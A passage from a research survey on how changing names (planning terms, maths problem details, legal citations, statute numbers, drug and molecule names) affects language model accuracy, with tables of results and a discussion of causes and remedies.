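| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 | – |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

The models without built-in reasoning failed almost completely once the names changed. o1-preview solved nearly all of the problems with ordinary names, but just over half with misleading ones. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar drop for o1-preview on another planning task, from 94% to 52%.

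Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether the older models failed because they didn't know what the new words stood for. They gave GPT-4 a translation of the new names back into the ordinary ones, and it solved 10% of the problems, far below the 35% it solved when the problems used ordinary names throughout. Like the household agents that could match "novel" to "book" in a list, GPT-4 had the information it needed but mostly failed to use it while carrying out the task.

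The random-string version doesn't show that meaningless names are harder for o1-preview than misleading ones, because the researchers also switched that version from English to PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. They had found that earlier models did worse with PDDL.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, on the same 40 Blocksworld problems, keeping the format fixed while replacing more of the names with meaningless ones. The model solved 27 problems with no names replaced, 25 with a quarter replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all.

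Forty problems is a small test, but the overall drop is probably not due to chance. The model originally failed 13 problems. By McNemar's test, the fall from 27 solved problems to 16 would be statistically significant unless the model solved at least 11 of those 13 after the renaming, which is hard to believe given how much worse it did overall. However, some of the failures may be formatting errors. Debnath and colleagues rejected any plan that used an action name missing from the renamed description, even if the action was right and only its name was wrong.

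### How far the planning gap has closed

By 2026, the best model in a much harder test performed only slightly worse when the names changed. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They then replaced the name of every action, object and relation with a random string. The models could not use software, and a program checked every plan.

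| Model | Solved with real names | Solved with random strings | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The best specialised planning program, which is unaffected by names, solved 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than that with real names and almost as many with random strings.

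Corrêa and colleagues don't say how many problems each model gained and lost, but GPT-5's net loss of 53 is statistically significant whatever those numbers are. Gemini 3.1 Pro's net loss of 14 would be significant only if no more than 50 of the 360 results changed, so it could be noise. On transport problems, Gemini did slightly better with random strings, solving 34 instead of 30.

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all of its ability even in renamed domains that it didn't recognise. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their rules alone, so it could have used methods it had learned for the familiar versions. In those four, the number of problems it solved fell from 104 to 97. It never recognised the other four domains, where the number fell from 141 to 134. Recognition may have helped with some problems, but it can't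 explain why the model did nearly as well as before in those last four.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random and sometimes reached its length limit, so some of its remaining failures may come from running out of space. Hundreds of random strings are also hard to keep track of, as were the look-alike variable names in Le and colleagues' programs. A test with short, distinct, invented words would separate this difficulty from the loss of meaning.

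### New names and numbers in school mathematics

GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its questions into templates and made 50 versions of each, changing the names, the numbers or both. New names for people, foods and places don't change the answer, but new numbers do, so a drop in accuracy with new numbers could come from harder arithmetic.

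Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, mostly small open ones, from 2023 and 2024. When only the names changed, average accuracy stayed fairly close to the original, though it varied between sets of 100 questions that differed only in their names. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more. When both changed, Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason formally, but GPT-4o's result gives that claim little support.

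There was also a statistical objection to the claim. A score of 87 out of 100 has a margin of error of nearly 7 points, but Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original scores as exact when they tested for significance. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued that the test should allow for sampling error in both sets of questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in a later version of their paper that their results would not be significant if the test did this.

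They reject the assumptions, however. They argue that a model should get a question right under every set of names if it understands the question, and wrong under every set if it doesn't. Any variation would then be a sign of weak reasoning, even if the average stayed the same. In effect, they prefer the flip rate to the net drop, which is reasonable for a renaming test. They show that Gemma 2 9B does vary in this way, but some of that variation may be the noise that appears even when nothing changes.

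Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for which versions come from the same template. Only 8 showed a significant change in accuracy. The numbers in the new questions also tended to be larger than in the originals, and adjusting for this removed the significant change in four of the eight. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data. With only 100 original questions, the analysis could easily have missed a small real effect in some of the other 12.

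The largest drops in *GSM-Symbolic*, of up to 65 points, came from adding an irrelevant detail. One question asks how many kiwis Oliver has after three days of picking and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. People often quote this result alongside the results for names, though it isn't a renaming test.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a similar test of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original questions with added details were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details and GPT-5.5 checked whether each was irrelevant. On the unchecked questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 questions that passed the check, no model's accuracy fell by more than about 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

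Better models can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o was also in the original study. It appears that many of the added details were ambiguous, which led models to change their calculations as a reasonable reader might have. Still, the 117 questions were written by one model and filtered by another, so they may not match the originals closely.

### Famous puzzles with a word changed

A famous puzzle from 1983 describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Many people choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first.

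Jiang and colleagues also used this puzzle as a solved example before asking models 500 new questions of the same type. When they changed "Linda" to "Bob" in the example but kept the new questions the same, accuracy fell in all nine models, which date from 2023 and 2024. The models had apparently learned to associate the name "Linda" with this kind of trick question, so seeing it helped them avoid the mistake.

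In the Taylor Swift test, models made fewer mistakes when an unknown name replaced a celebrity's, as the researchers had predicted. Replacing a famous name can therefore lower or raise accuracy, depending on whether the name was a helpful clue or a distraction.

Jiang and colleagues also changed the logical words in short arguments. In one, the premises are that all roses are flowers and that some flowers soon fade, and the conclusion is that some roses soon fade. This doesn't follow, because the flowers that fade might not include any roses. Most models, though not Llama 3 70B, judged such arguments less accurately when "some" was replaced with "a subset of" and "all" was removed. The new wording isn't quite equivalent, because "some" means at least one, while a subset in mathematics can be empty. If the subset may be empty, the reworded conclusion is always true, and a model would be right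 to accept the argument. In everyday English, though, "a subset of roses" suggests at least a few roses, which leaves the argument invalid.

The researchers describe their results as evidence that models rely on "token bias" and are not yet "genuine reasoners". The results support the claim about token bias well for these models. But the claim about genuine reasoning sets a standard that people don't meet either. The Linda puzzle is famous because irrelevant details sway human judgment. A model can use a name as a shortcut and still do some reasoning.

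Names still affect the answers of some newer models. In 2026, Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", and found that the gender and national origin of the names both influenced the answers. Most of the models were open, but the test also included GPT-5.4-mini. A bigger problem than names was that most models favoured either "yes" or "no" regardless of the logic. Only 9 did better than chance both when the correct answer was "yes" and when it was "no". Rewording a negative question, such as by replacing "not correct" with "incorrect", changed accuracy by up to 64 points.

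## Legal citations, renumbered statutes and changed party names

Lawyers have several names for the same court decision. The US Supreme Court's 1973 abortion decision is Roe v. Wade, and also 410 U.S. 113, because it begins on page 113 of volume 410 of the U.S. Reports, the official series. A commercial series, the Supreme Court Reporter, prints the same opinion at 93 S. Ct. 705. These parallel citations are co-referring names, like Tylenol and acetaminophen.

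Statutes have several names too. "I.R.C. section 152" and "26 U.S.C. § 152" are the same section of US tax law, because the Internal Revenue Code is title 26 of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. Popular names such as "Obamacare" are less exact. It refers to the Affordable Care Act, whose provisions are spread over several titles of the Code, so no single section number can replace the name.

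### When a rule gets a new number

The European Union's rule against cartels was Article 85 of the treaty that took effect in 1958. It became Article 81 in 1999 and Article 101 in 2009. The wording hardly changed, but the number also indicates a period and the judgments that belong to it. Until May 2004, only the European Commission could exempt an agreement from the ban under the article's third paragraph. National courts and competition authorities can now apply that exception themselves. Replacing "Article 85" with "Article 101" therefore changes the right answer to "Who can apply the exception in paragraph 3?", and for Article 81 the answer depends on the year.

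An old number can also come to refer to something else, like the swapped function names in Python. Article 85 of the current treaty concerns Eurojust, an agency that helps national prosecutors work together. Vietnam's 2012 Labor Code covered annual leave in Article 111. Its 2019 replacement covers annual leave in Article 113 and weekly breaks in Article 111. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) compares the 178 article numbers that occur in both codes. For 155 of them, the old and new articles share less than a quarter of their three-word phrases.

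Old and new statute numbers aren't interchangeable, even when a reliable table matches them. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) uses a published table that links China's Civil Code to the statutes it replaced. It counts a model as wrong if it applies the Code's contract rules to a case that the earlier Contract Law governs, even if the two articles correspond. A test with renumbered statutes therefore has to state the date of the events, or ask only about parts of the rule that haven't changed.

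### Replacing a real citation with an invented one

A limited search found no published test that compares a model's answers about the same decision under two of its real citations. The closest experiments replace real citations with invented ones in questions from a dataset called CaseHOLD. Each question is a passage in which a US judge cites an earlier case, with the judge's summary of that case's holding (the point of law it decided) removed. The model has to choose the missing summary from five options.

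Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, used GPT-4o-mini to replace the case names and citations in 5,314 of these passages with made-up ones, keeping the legal discussion the same. On a measure similar to accuracy, GPT-4o (2024) scored 0.744 with the original passages and 0.728 with the rewritten ones. It gave the same answer to both versions 88% of the time.

The drop is small but probably real. If accuracy fell by the same 1.6 points, the model lost about 85 more correct answers than it gained. About 640 answers changed, so McNemar's statistic would be at least 85²/640, or 11.3. The rewriting itself may have caused some of the drop. In one example, the new citation places a federal appeals decision in the Pacific Reporter, which prints state court decisions.

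Arvin concludes that GPT-4o's score probably doesn't come from memorised cases. That is reasonable, but the passage around a citation often reveals the answer, so the model may not need to know the case. An invented citation also doesn't refer to a real case. Like the letter X in a logic puzzle, it tests how well a model performs without a familiar name, not whether the model connects two names for one case.

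*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) similarly replaced the cited case's name with "Doe v. Roe". Open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters changed their answers in 0 to 21.7% of cases, depending on the model. Each model had at most 24 usable cases, so the highest figure represents about five changed answers. "Doe v. Roe" is also not quite neutral, since US courts use both names for anonymous parties.

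Arvin takes stable answers as a good sign, because the model isn't reciting, but Sadhu and colleagues take them as evidence that a model's answer may not depend on the authority it names. In CaseHOLD, though, the passage often reveals the answer, so a stable answer there isn't a fault.

### Famous and obscure cases

A model can't recognise a case under two citations if it knows nothing about the case. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models from 2023 on random samples of US federal cases, 5,000 from each of three levels of court. The questions included who wrote the majority opinion and whether the court affirmed the decision below. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. The models did better on more prominent cases, much as models in Nishida and colleagues' study did better on widely discussed people and places.

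Almost all the questions about a single case gave both its name and its citation, so the results can't show which one the models relied on. The exception gave the name and asked for the citation.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured false citations in documents that the models wrote themselves. They gave 92 drafting requests to eight ChatGPT models released between 2023 and 2025. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or if its name and number belonged to different cases. For example, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" is false because 995 F.2d 348 is Malcolm v. National Gypsum. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false, compared with 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

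These rates are much lower than the ones Dahl and colleagues found, partly because the models could choose cases they knew. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 later citations. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes while citing less famous cases, with a median as low as 105. Liu and colleagues don't report error rates by prominence, so it is unclear how much a case's fame still helps a current model.

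Models seem to have more trouble with precedents than with statutes. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found errors in 66.9% of references to precedents but only 14.8% of references to statutes in answers by models including GPT-4o and o3. This is probably because there are far more precedents, and most appear in few texts.

### Remembering a statute and reading one

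A wrong answer about a statute can come from misremembering the rule or from misapplying it. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested a late version of GPT-3 for both errors.

GPT-3's memory for section numbers was very poor. The researchers gave it the numbers of 530 sections of the U.S. Code and asked for the text. GPT-3 always produced text in the style of a statute but never the exact words. When they compared each answer with every section in the same title, the requested section was the best match only 8 times. Given the text without its number, GPT-3 named the right title and section 68 times. It attributed one section to an act from 2016, getting the act's name slightly wrong, but then answered that the text was not in the U.S. Code, so it nearly recalled one name for the law without connecting it to the other.

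To test reading without memory, the researchers wrote statutes with invented terms. In one, section 1001(a) defines a "rolang" as any soultratessly or any parkinse. Section 1001(b) defines a soultratessly as any oxideney or any chastiles, and section 1001(c) defines a parkinse as any portle or any frestes. When asked whether section 1001(b) applies to Alexis, who is a portle, GPT-3 answered yes. The correct answer is no, because portles come under section 1001(c). The table shows GPT-3's accuracy on such questions, where guessing would score 50%.

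| Alternatives in each definition | Levels of definition | No solved examples | Two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 78% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 70% | 98% |
| 4 | 2 | 69% | 97% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 87% |
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 81% |

GPT-3 could therefore apply rules it had never seen, but it often failed to without examples. In nearly all of its mistakes without examples, it concluded that a section applied when it didn't. Accuracy was about the same when the researchers rewrote the definitions as numbered sentences, so the legal layout was not the main problem. GPT-3's best score on questions about real tax law was 71%, with the statute in the prompt.

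Some of its errors came from looking at the wrong subsection. In *BLT* (2023), the same researchers separately tested whether models could find the right passage, asking them for the text at a given citation, the citation for a given text, or the place where a statute defines a term. The answer is always in the prompt, so a section number works like a variable name in a program. With the shortest texts, GPT-4o averaged 94.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97.0%. Both scores may be too high, because the questions were already online when the developers trained these models. With texts about eight times as long, both models scored below 70%. Training on similar questions raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo to at least 98% on every task with short texts, so its earlier failures don't reflect a fixed limit.

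In one task, the models sometimes recited a statute from memory instead of using the text they were given. The researchers made a small change to a real statute and asked for the text of the changed subsection. GPT-4-turbo gave the old wording 44 times in 1,000, and GPT-4o 10 times. A lawyer who pastes in a newly amended law could therefore get an answer about the version it replaced.

Nobody appears to have repeated the questions about invented statutes with newer models. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) ran a related test, changing the figures in real US tax rules, in the taxpayers' circumstances, or in both. They gave the models the rules and asked some questions with yes-or-no answers and others that required the exact tax. The table shows per cent accuracy with the original rules, then with changed rules, then with changed rules and circumstances.

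| Model | Yes-or-no questions with figures | Exact tax |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98 / 85 / 73 | 80 / 77 / 74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 99 / 84 / 75 | 81 / 75 / 73 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 95 / 84 / 85 | 49 / 30 / 34 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 80 / 81 / 84 | 42 / 49 / 32 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 80 / 81 / 80 | 10 / 20 / 15 |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that memorised test questions had inflated the original scores. The yes-or-no results seem to support this, but the altered yes-or-no questions may be a poor measure of ability. With changed rules, strong and weak models all score between 81% and 85%, and when the circumstances change too, GPT-4o beats GPT-5, even though GPT-4o can hardly ever work out the exact tax. GPT-5's accuracy on the exact tax fell by only 3 points when the rules changed, which could easily be chance on about 100 problems. This is better evidence that GPT-5 can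 apply a rule that differs from the one it learned, although Claude Opus 4's 19-point drop shows that not every model from 2025 could.

The researchers also paraphrased cases that involved no calculation, without changing the correct answers. GPT-5 scored 90% on both versions, and the other models showed no consistent drop.

### Changing the parties' names

US court decisions are free to copy and appear on many websites, so a model may remember who won a case. Renaming the parties can remove that clue. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) therefore renamed the people and organisations in its summaries of 500 appeals cases as a precaution, but renaming was not what it tested.

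The researchers kept the names of states, countries and government agencies, which often matter legally. For example, a government may be immune from a claim that would succeed against a company. "Inc." after a name indicates a corporation, and that can affect which court may hear the case. Replacing a company's name with a person's could therefore change the right answer.

A personal name may suggest someone's race, sex or national origin, which a court should normally ignore in deciding guilt or liability. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tests whether models ignore these traits. Its 3,000 scenarios cover ten kinds of decision, including criminal justice, and each has two versions that differ in an irrelevant feature, such as whether the person is James Smith or Jamal Washington. GPT-5.2's decisions changed between versions more often in 300 extra scenarios built from real criminal records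 than in the artificial ones.

Flips alone don't establish racial bias, because some happen by chance. Researchers need to check whether changing the name in a given direction makes decisions harsher more often than more lenient. They should also keep the parties in the same order. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed some verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the party presented first, and Claude Haiku the party presented second.

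### What a citation test would need

A direct test could ask a model what the court decided in 410 U.S. 113 and then in 93 S. Ct. 705, without giving the case name either time. This pair works well because both series print only Supreme Court decisions, so neither citation gives a better clue to the court. A number from the legal database Westlaw, such as 2019 WL 1396975, shows the year but not the court.

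Researchers would have to verify every pair. A free database may not be enough, since Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that a direct lookup in CourtListener, a large public collection of opinions, couldn't find. Researchers should also remove references to particular pages. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) explains that a citation such as 217 F.R.D. 309, 322 refers to page 322 of one series, and that the same passage will usually be on a different page in another.

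The questions should be about the holding, with wrong options taken from similar cases. A third version with an invented citation would show which questions a model can answer without knowing the case, and the researchers could then set those aside. The cases should range from famous to obscure, and the researchers should estimate how often each citation appears in public text.

Finally, the model should have to name the case that each citation refers to. As with drug names, this step separates citations the model never learned from those it knows but fails to use. Scoring should ignore punctuation and abbreviations, since *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) found that six models formatted legal citations perfectly only 42.6% of the time.

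## What the cases have in common and where they differ

GPT-4o's accuracy on legal questions fell by less than 2 percentage points with invented citations, while some agents' accuracy fell by more than 70 points with synonyms for household objects. The table compares the main cases. Its fourth column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after renaming.

| Study and change of name | Was the old name informative? | Could the model match the names? | Change | Models |
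|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallifant and colleagues: generic drug names to brand names | Often, through class endings | Over 97% of them, for larger models | −4 on average | 2023–24 |
| Saadi and Wang: common names of molecules to SMILES | Often, through the same endings | At most 12% of them, without options | −19 to −43 (medical use); +13 to +28 (benzene ring) | 2024–25 |
| Nishida and colleagues: Wikipedia titles to aliases | Sometimes | Barely better than guessing | −15 | Pythia-12B (2023) |
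| Kim and colleagues: household objects to synonyms | Yes, it matched the label in view | Almost 80% of them, for 7B models | −18 to −77 | 2024–25 |
| Spiess and colleagues: names in short programs to unsuitable ones | Yes, but the code was enough | The code defines each name | −1 | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) |
| *Schrödinger's Code Repository*: names throughout software projects | Yes | The code defines each name | −6 to −7 | 2025–26 |
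| Corrêa and colleagues: names in planning problems to random strings | Yes, but the rules were enough | The rules define each name | −15 (GPT-5); −4 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 2025–26 |
| Arvin: real legal citations to invented ones | Only if the model knew the case | No, the new citation has no referent | −2 | GPT-4o (2024) |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues: names in school mathematics | No | Not needed | Near 0 on average | 2023–24 |

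Renaming tends to lower accuracy only slightly when the question shows what the name refers to, as code and planning rules do. It tends to lower accuracy more when the model has to connect the new name to something it learned, or can see, under the old one. The drug exams seem to be an exception because models can answer many of those questions from the options and the rest of the text.

The age of the models complicates this comparison because the newest ones appear only in the rows on code and planning, where the input defines the names. The shrinking losses from renaming in those rows don't show that current models are also reliable with drug names, molecules or aliases.

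### Five causes and what each predicts

A drop in accuracy after renaming can have at least five causes:

- Unknown link: the model hasn't learned that the two names refer to the same thing. It should fail to match them when asked, and telling it that they match should help.
- Unused link: the model can match the names but doesn't do so while answering. Accuracy should drop even for names that it matches correctly.
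- Rare name: the new name is less common in the training data. Replacing a rare name with a common one should raise accuracy.
- Lost or false clue: the old name hinted at the answer, or the new one hints at something else. The drop should be larger for informative names, and misleading names should do more harm than neutral ones.
- Memorised wording: the model learned the answer together with the exact question. The drop should disappear on questions written after its training, and rewording other parts of an old question should also do harm.

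These causes can occur together. A rare name is often the reason a link is unknown, for example.

All five results need to be compared with random variation, which is still large in some current models. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, twelve models answered 226 questions three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on only one or two of its three attempts for 13 questions, and GPT-6 Luna for 100. On those questions, two attempts picked at random would disagree two thirds of the time, which implies an overall flip rate of about 4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and almost 30% for GPT-6 Luna. The 24% that Pythia-12B showed with aliases would therefore be far above random variation for Claude Opus 5.5 but not for GPT-6 Luna.

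*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the opinions models give also vary. Eight models gave answers that conflicted with their earlier ones 13% of the time on average, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### Experiments that separate the causes

Each pair of causes makes at least one prediction that differs:

| Causes | Experiment | How to read the result |
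|---|---|---|
| Unknown or unused link | Keep only names the model can match | A remaining drop points to an unused link |
| Unknown link or rare name | Compare equally rare names that the model can and can't match | If both do badly, rarity matters in itself |
| Unknown link or lost clue | Invent a name with the old ending | If it works almost as well as the real name, the ending was the clue |
| Unknown link or memorised wording | Write new questions | A remaining drop points to the link |
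| Unused link or rare name | Teach a fact under a rare name, then ask under a common one the model can match | Failure points to an unused link |
| Unused link or lost clue | Swap two uninformative names the model can match | A remaining drop points to an unused link |
| Unused link or memorised wording | Write new questions with names the model can match | A remaining drop points to an unused link |
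| Rare name or lost clue | Compare informative and uninformative names that are equally common | A larger drop for informative names points to clues |
| Rare name or memorised wording | Replace a rare name with a common one | A gain points to rarity, a loss to memorised wording |
| Lost clue or memorised wording | Keep the name and reword the rest | A drop points to memorised wording |

Saadi and Wang came closest to distinguishing a model that doesn't know two names refer to the same thing from one that knows but doesn't use that knowledge. Given molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes chemical structure as text, ChemDFM-v2.0 gave the right medical use for 3.2% of the 62 molecules it could name and 3.6% of the rest. If naming the molecule were the only obstacle, the model should have done far better on those 62.

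Asking a model whether two names match is an imperfect test of whether it has learned the link between them. In Nishida and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, Pythia-12B accepted 50% of true initialisms and 46% of true long names, but initialisms disrupted its answers about facts much more than long names did. Spelling variants disrupted its answers least, yet it accepted only 31% of the true ones. A model can evidently use a link that it fails to confirm when asked, so a failed match doesn't prove that it hasn't learned the link.

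No single cause fits every row of the first table. Much of the trouble most general models have with SMILES comes from not knowing the link between the two names. The household agents are the best example of models knowing a link but not using it, because they could match most synonyms in a list and did much better once a program replaced the word. False clues clearly mislead models that judge descriptions of code. Memorised wording probably contributes to the losses on famous software projects, but it can't explain why GPT-4o performs differently with brand and generic names on newly written drug questions. Rarity is the hardest cause to isolate, because nearly all the tests replace a common name with a rarer one.

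### Probable and improbable text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) offer a more general explanation in *Embers of Autoregression*. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, so the researchers expected them to do better with probable text than with improbable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, varying how common the task was and how probable the input and the right answer were as text. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

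| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable | Accuracy, less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a sentence in a cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) bases the prediction about answers on a Bayesian analysis, which combines the evidence in the input with how likely each answer was beforehand. Suppose a model reads a coded message imperfectly, so that the evidence favours the right sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1. If both sentences are equally likely as English, the right one has a 95% probability (20/21). If the wrong one is 100 times more likely as English, the odds become 20 to 100 and the right one's probability falls to 17%. A program that decodes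 the message perfectly avoids this, because its evidence rules out every wrong sentence.

Renaming usually makes the question less probable but not the answer, and McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the input affects accuracy less than the probability of the output. By their account, accuracy should fall modestly in most renaming tests, and further when the model has to write the unfamiliar names itself, as in a plan made of random strings. GPT-4.1's complete failure on the renamed planning problems fits this prediction, though the difficulty of copying long random strings may also have contributed.

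A name's frequency can't be the whole explanation. SMILES codes are presumably much rarer than common names, yet all seven models in ChemIDBench detected benzene rings better from SMILES codes than from common names. How often a name occurs near the relevant fact may matter more than how often it occurs overall. Nishida and colleagues counted names and the things they refer to, but not how often names occur near particular facts.

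Reasoning models are still sensitive to probability, though less so. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests with o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first (99.9% against 100%), but used far more tokens on the second-letter version. When the researchers made a sorting task harder, o1-preview again did better on the common version than on the rare one.

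Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned for longer on renamed planning problems, and the software agents took more actions in renamed projects. Accuracy alone therefore understates how much unfamiliar names affect these models.

### How models split names into tokens

Software splits text into tokens before a model reads it. A common word is often a single token, while a rare name becomes several fragments, which the model has to combine before it can connect them with anything it has learned about the name. McCoy and colleagues list sensitivity to this splitting among the weaknesses of language models.

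Tokenization probably doesn't explain most of the failures with aliases. In Nishida and colleagues' test, models did best on names with an accent or full stop removed, even though that can change how a name splits into tokens. They had more trouble with initialisms than with long versions of names, which need more tokens.

Splitting could matter more for random strings and look-alike variable names, where the model has to distinguish many similar fragments. Researchers could test this by feeding an open model the same name split at different points, while keeping the name's frequency and clues the same.

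### Shared representations across names and languages

The best evidence that a model can store a concept once, whatever the wording, comes from translation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the internal activity representing smallness and oppositeness was the same in all three languages, while other activity determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for "small" with that for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

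Models' factual answers are less consistent across languages. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) asked multilingual models the same questions in different languages. Larger models were more accurate in most languages, but their answers were no more consistent between languages.

The link between different names for the same thing is weakest for molecules. After Saadi and Wang edited ChemDFM-v2.0 to give false uses for drugs under their common names, the model gave the false use for 22.1% of the drugs' SMILES codes, hardly more than the 19.8% for unrelated drugs. When the prompt also included the common name, the rate rose to 45.5%. The edit seems to have changed what the model associates with the common name but not with the SMILES code.

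These results are compatible. Training data contains many texts about smallness in many languages, but far fewer that connect a particular drug's SMILES code with its uses. A model probably shares knowledge between names to varying degrees, so it may use the same idea of smallness across languages yet fail to recall a fact about a person or drug under one of their names.

### Remedies

Several remedies work well, mostly by giving the model the familiar name. The table gives scores with the new name alone, with the remedy, and with the original name supplied.

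| Remedy | Model and test | New name | Remedy | Original name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the match in the prompt | ChemDFM-v2.0, medical use from SMILES | 2.1% | 36.3% | 38.6% |
| Looking up the name in a database | ChemDFM-v2.0, four kinds of drug fact | 2.4% | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| Replacing a synonym with a visible object's label | Qwen2.5-7B with GiGPO, household tasks | 12.1% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
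| Training on the link | Qwen2-72B, facts recalled per molecule | 0.01 | 0.85 | 1.34 |

Telling GPT-4 which new names matched which old ones helped much less with renamed Blocksworld problems, perhaps because it had to translate the names at every step of a plan.

Looking up a name takes little work and is easy to check, but it can't add facts the model never learned. Even with the database name in the prompt, ChemDFM-v2.0 got almost four in five answers wrong. TxAgent, which looked up the drug information itself, did equally well with brand and generic names, so retrieving the facts is the better remedy where a good database exists.

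Saadi and Wang's method trains the model on its own responses when it also sees the common name, without giving it correct answers. For the molecules they selected for training, the method raised ChemDFM-v2.0's accuracy with SMILES input from 2.1% to 51.4% on medical uses and from zero to 27.6% on the protein a drug acts on. The model also kept 94.1% of its answers about benzene rings, but each molecule needed its own add-on.

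Reasoning before answering helps most when the model can work out for itself what the new name refers to. It can do this in planning problems, where the rules are in the prompt, but the models in ChemIDBench could seldom do it for SMILES codes.

### Reliability in the strongest models of late 2026

The closest recent evidence on the strongest models comes from a test that changes more than names. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants that differ in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*), so a wrong answer on one of them may not be caused by a changed name.

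The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeats and variants, the five averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

That drop is about what occasional, unrelated mistakes would produce. Even if the variants made no difference, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The researchers also chose starting questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong, so the scores probably understate reliability on easy questions in general. 73% of the wrong answers involved reading an image, which most renaming tests don't require. To measure the effect of names, researchers could build groups of text-only questions that differ only in one name and ask each version several times.

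## Whether a failed renaming test shows a lack of understanding

Suppose a model answers a question about an acetaminophen overdose correctly but gets it wrong when the question says "Tylenol". Many people would conclude that the model doesn't really understand what it is talking about. Their reasoning seems to go like this:

1. To understand a name is to grasp its referent.
2. Anyone who grasps the referent will answer a question about it in the same way under any of its names.
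3. The model answers differently under two names for the same thing.
4. So the model doesn't understand at least one of those names.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, but it is narrow. A model that fails to understand "Tylenol" may understand thousands of other words. A critic would need failures across many kinds of names to show that language models don't understand language in general, and the results vary too much to support that claim.

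Renaming tests measure only whether the model answers differently when something is renamed. One changed answer isn't enough to show this, because some models also change their answers when the names stay the same. The other two premises are philosophical, and both face well-known objections.

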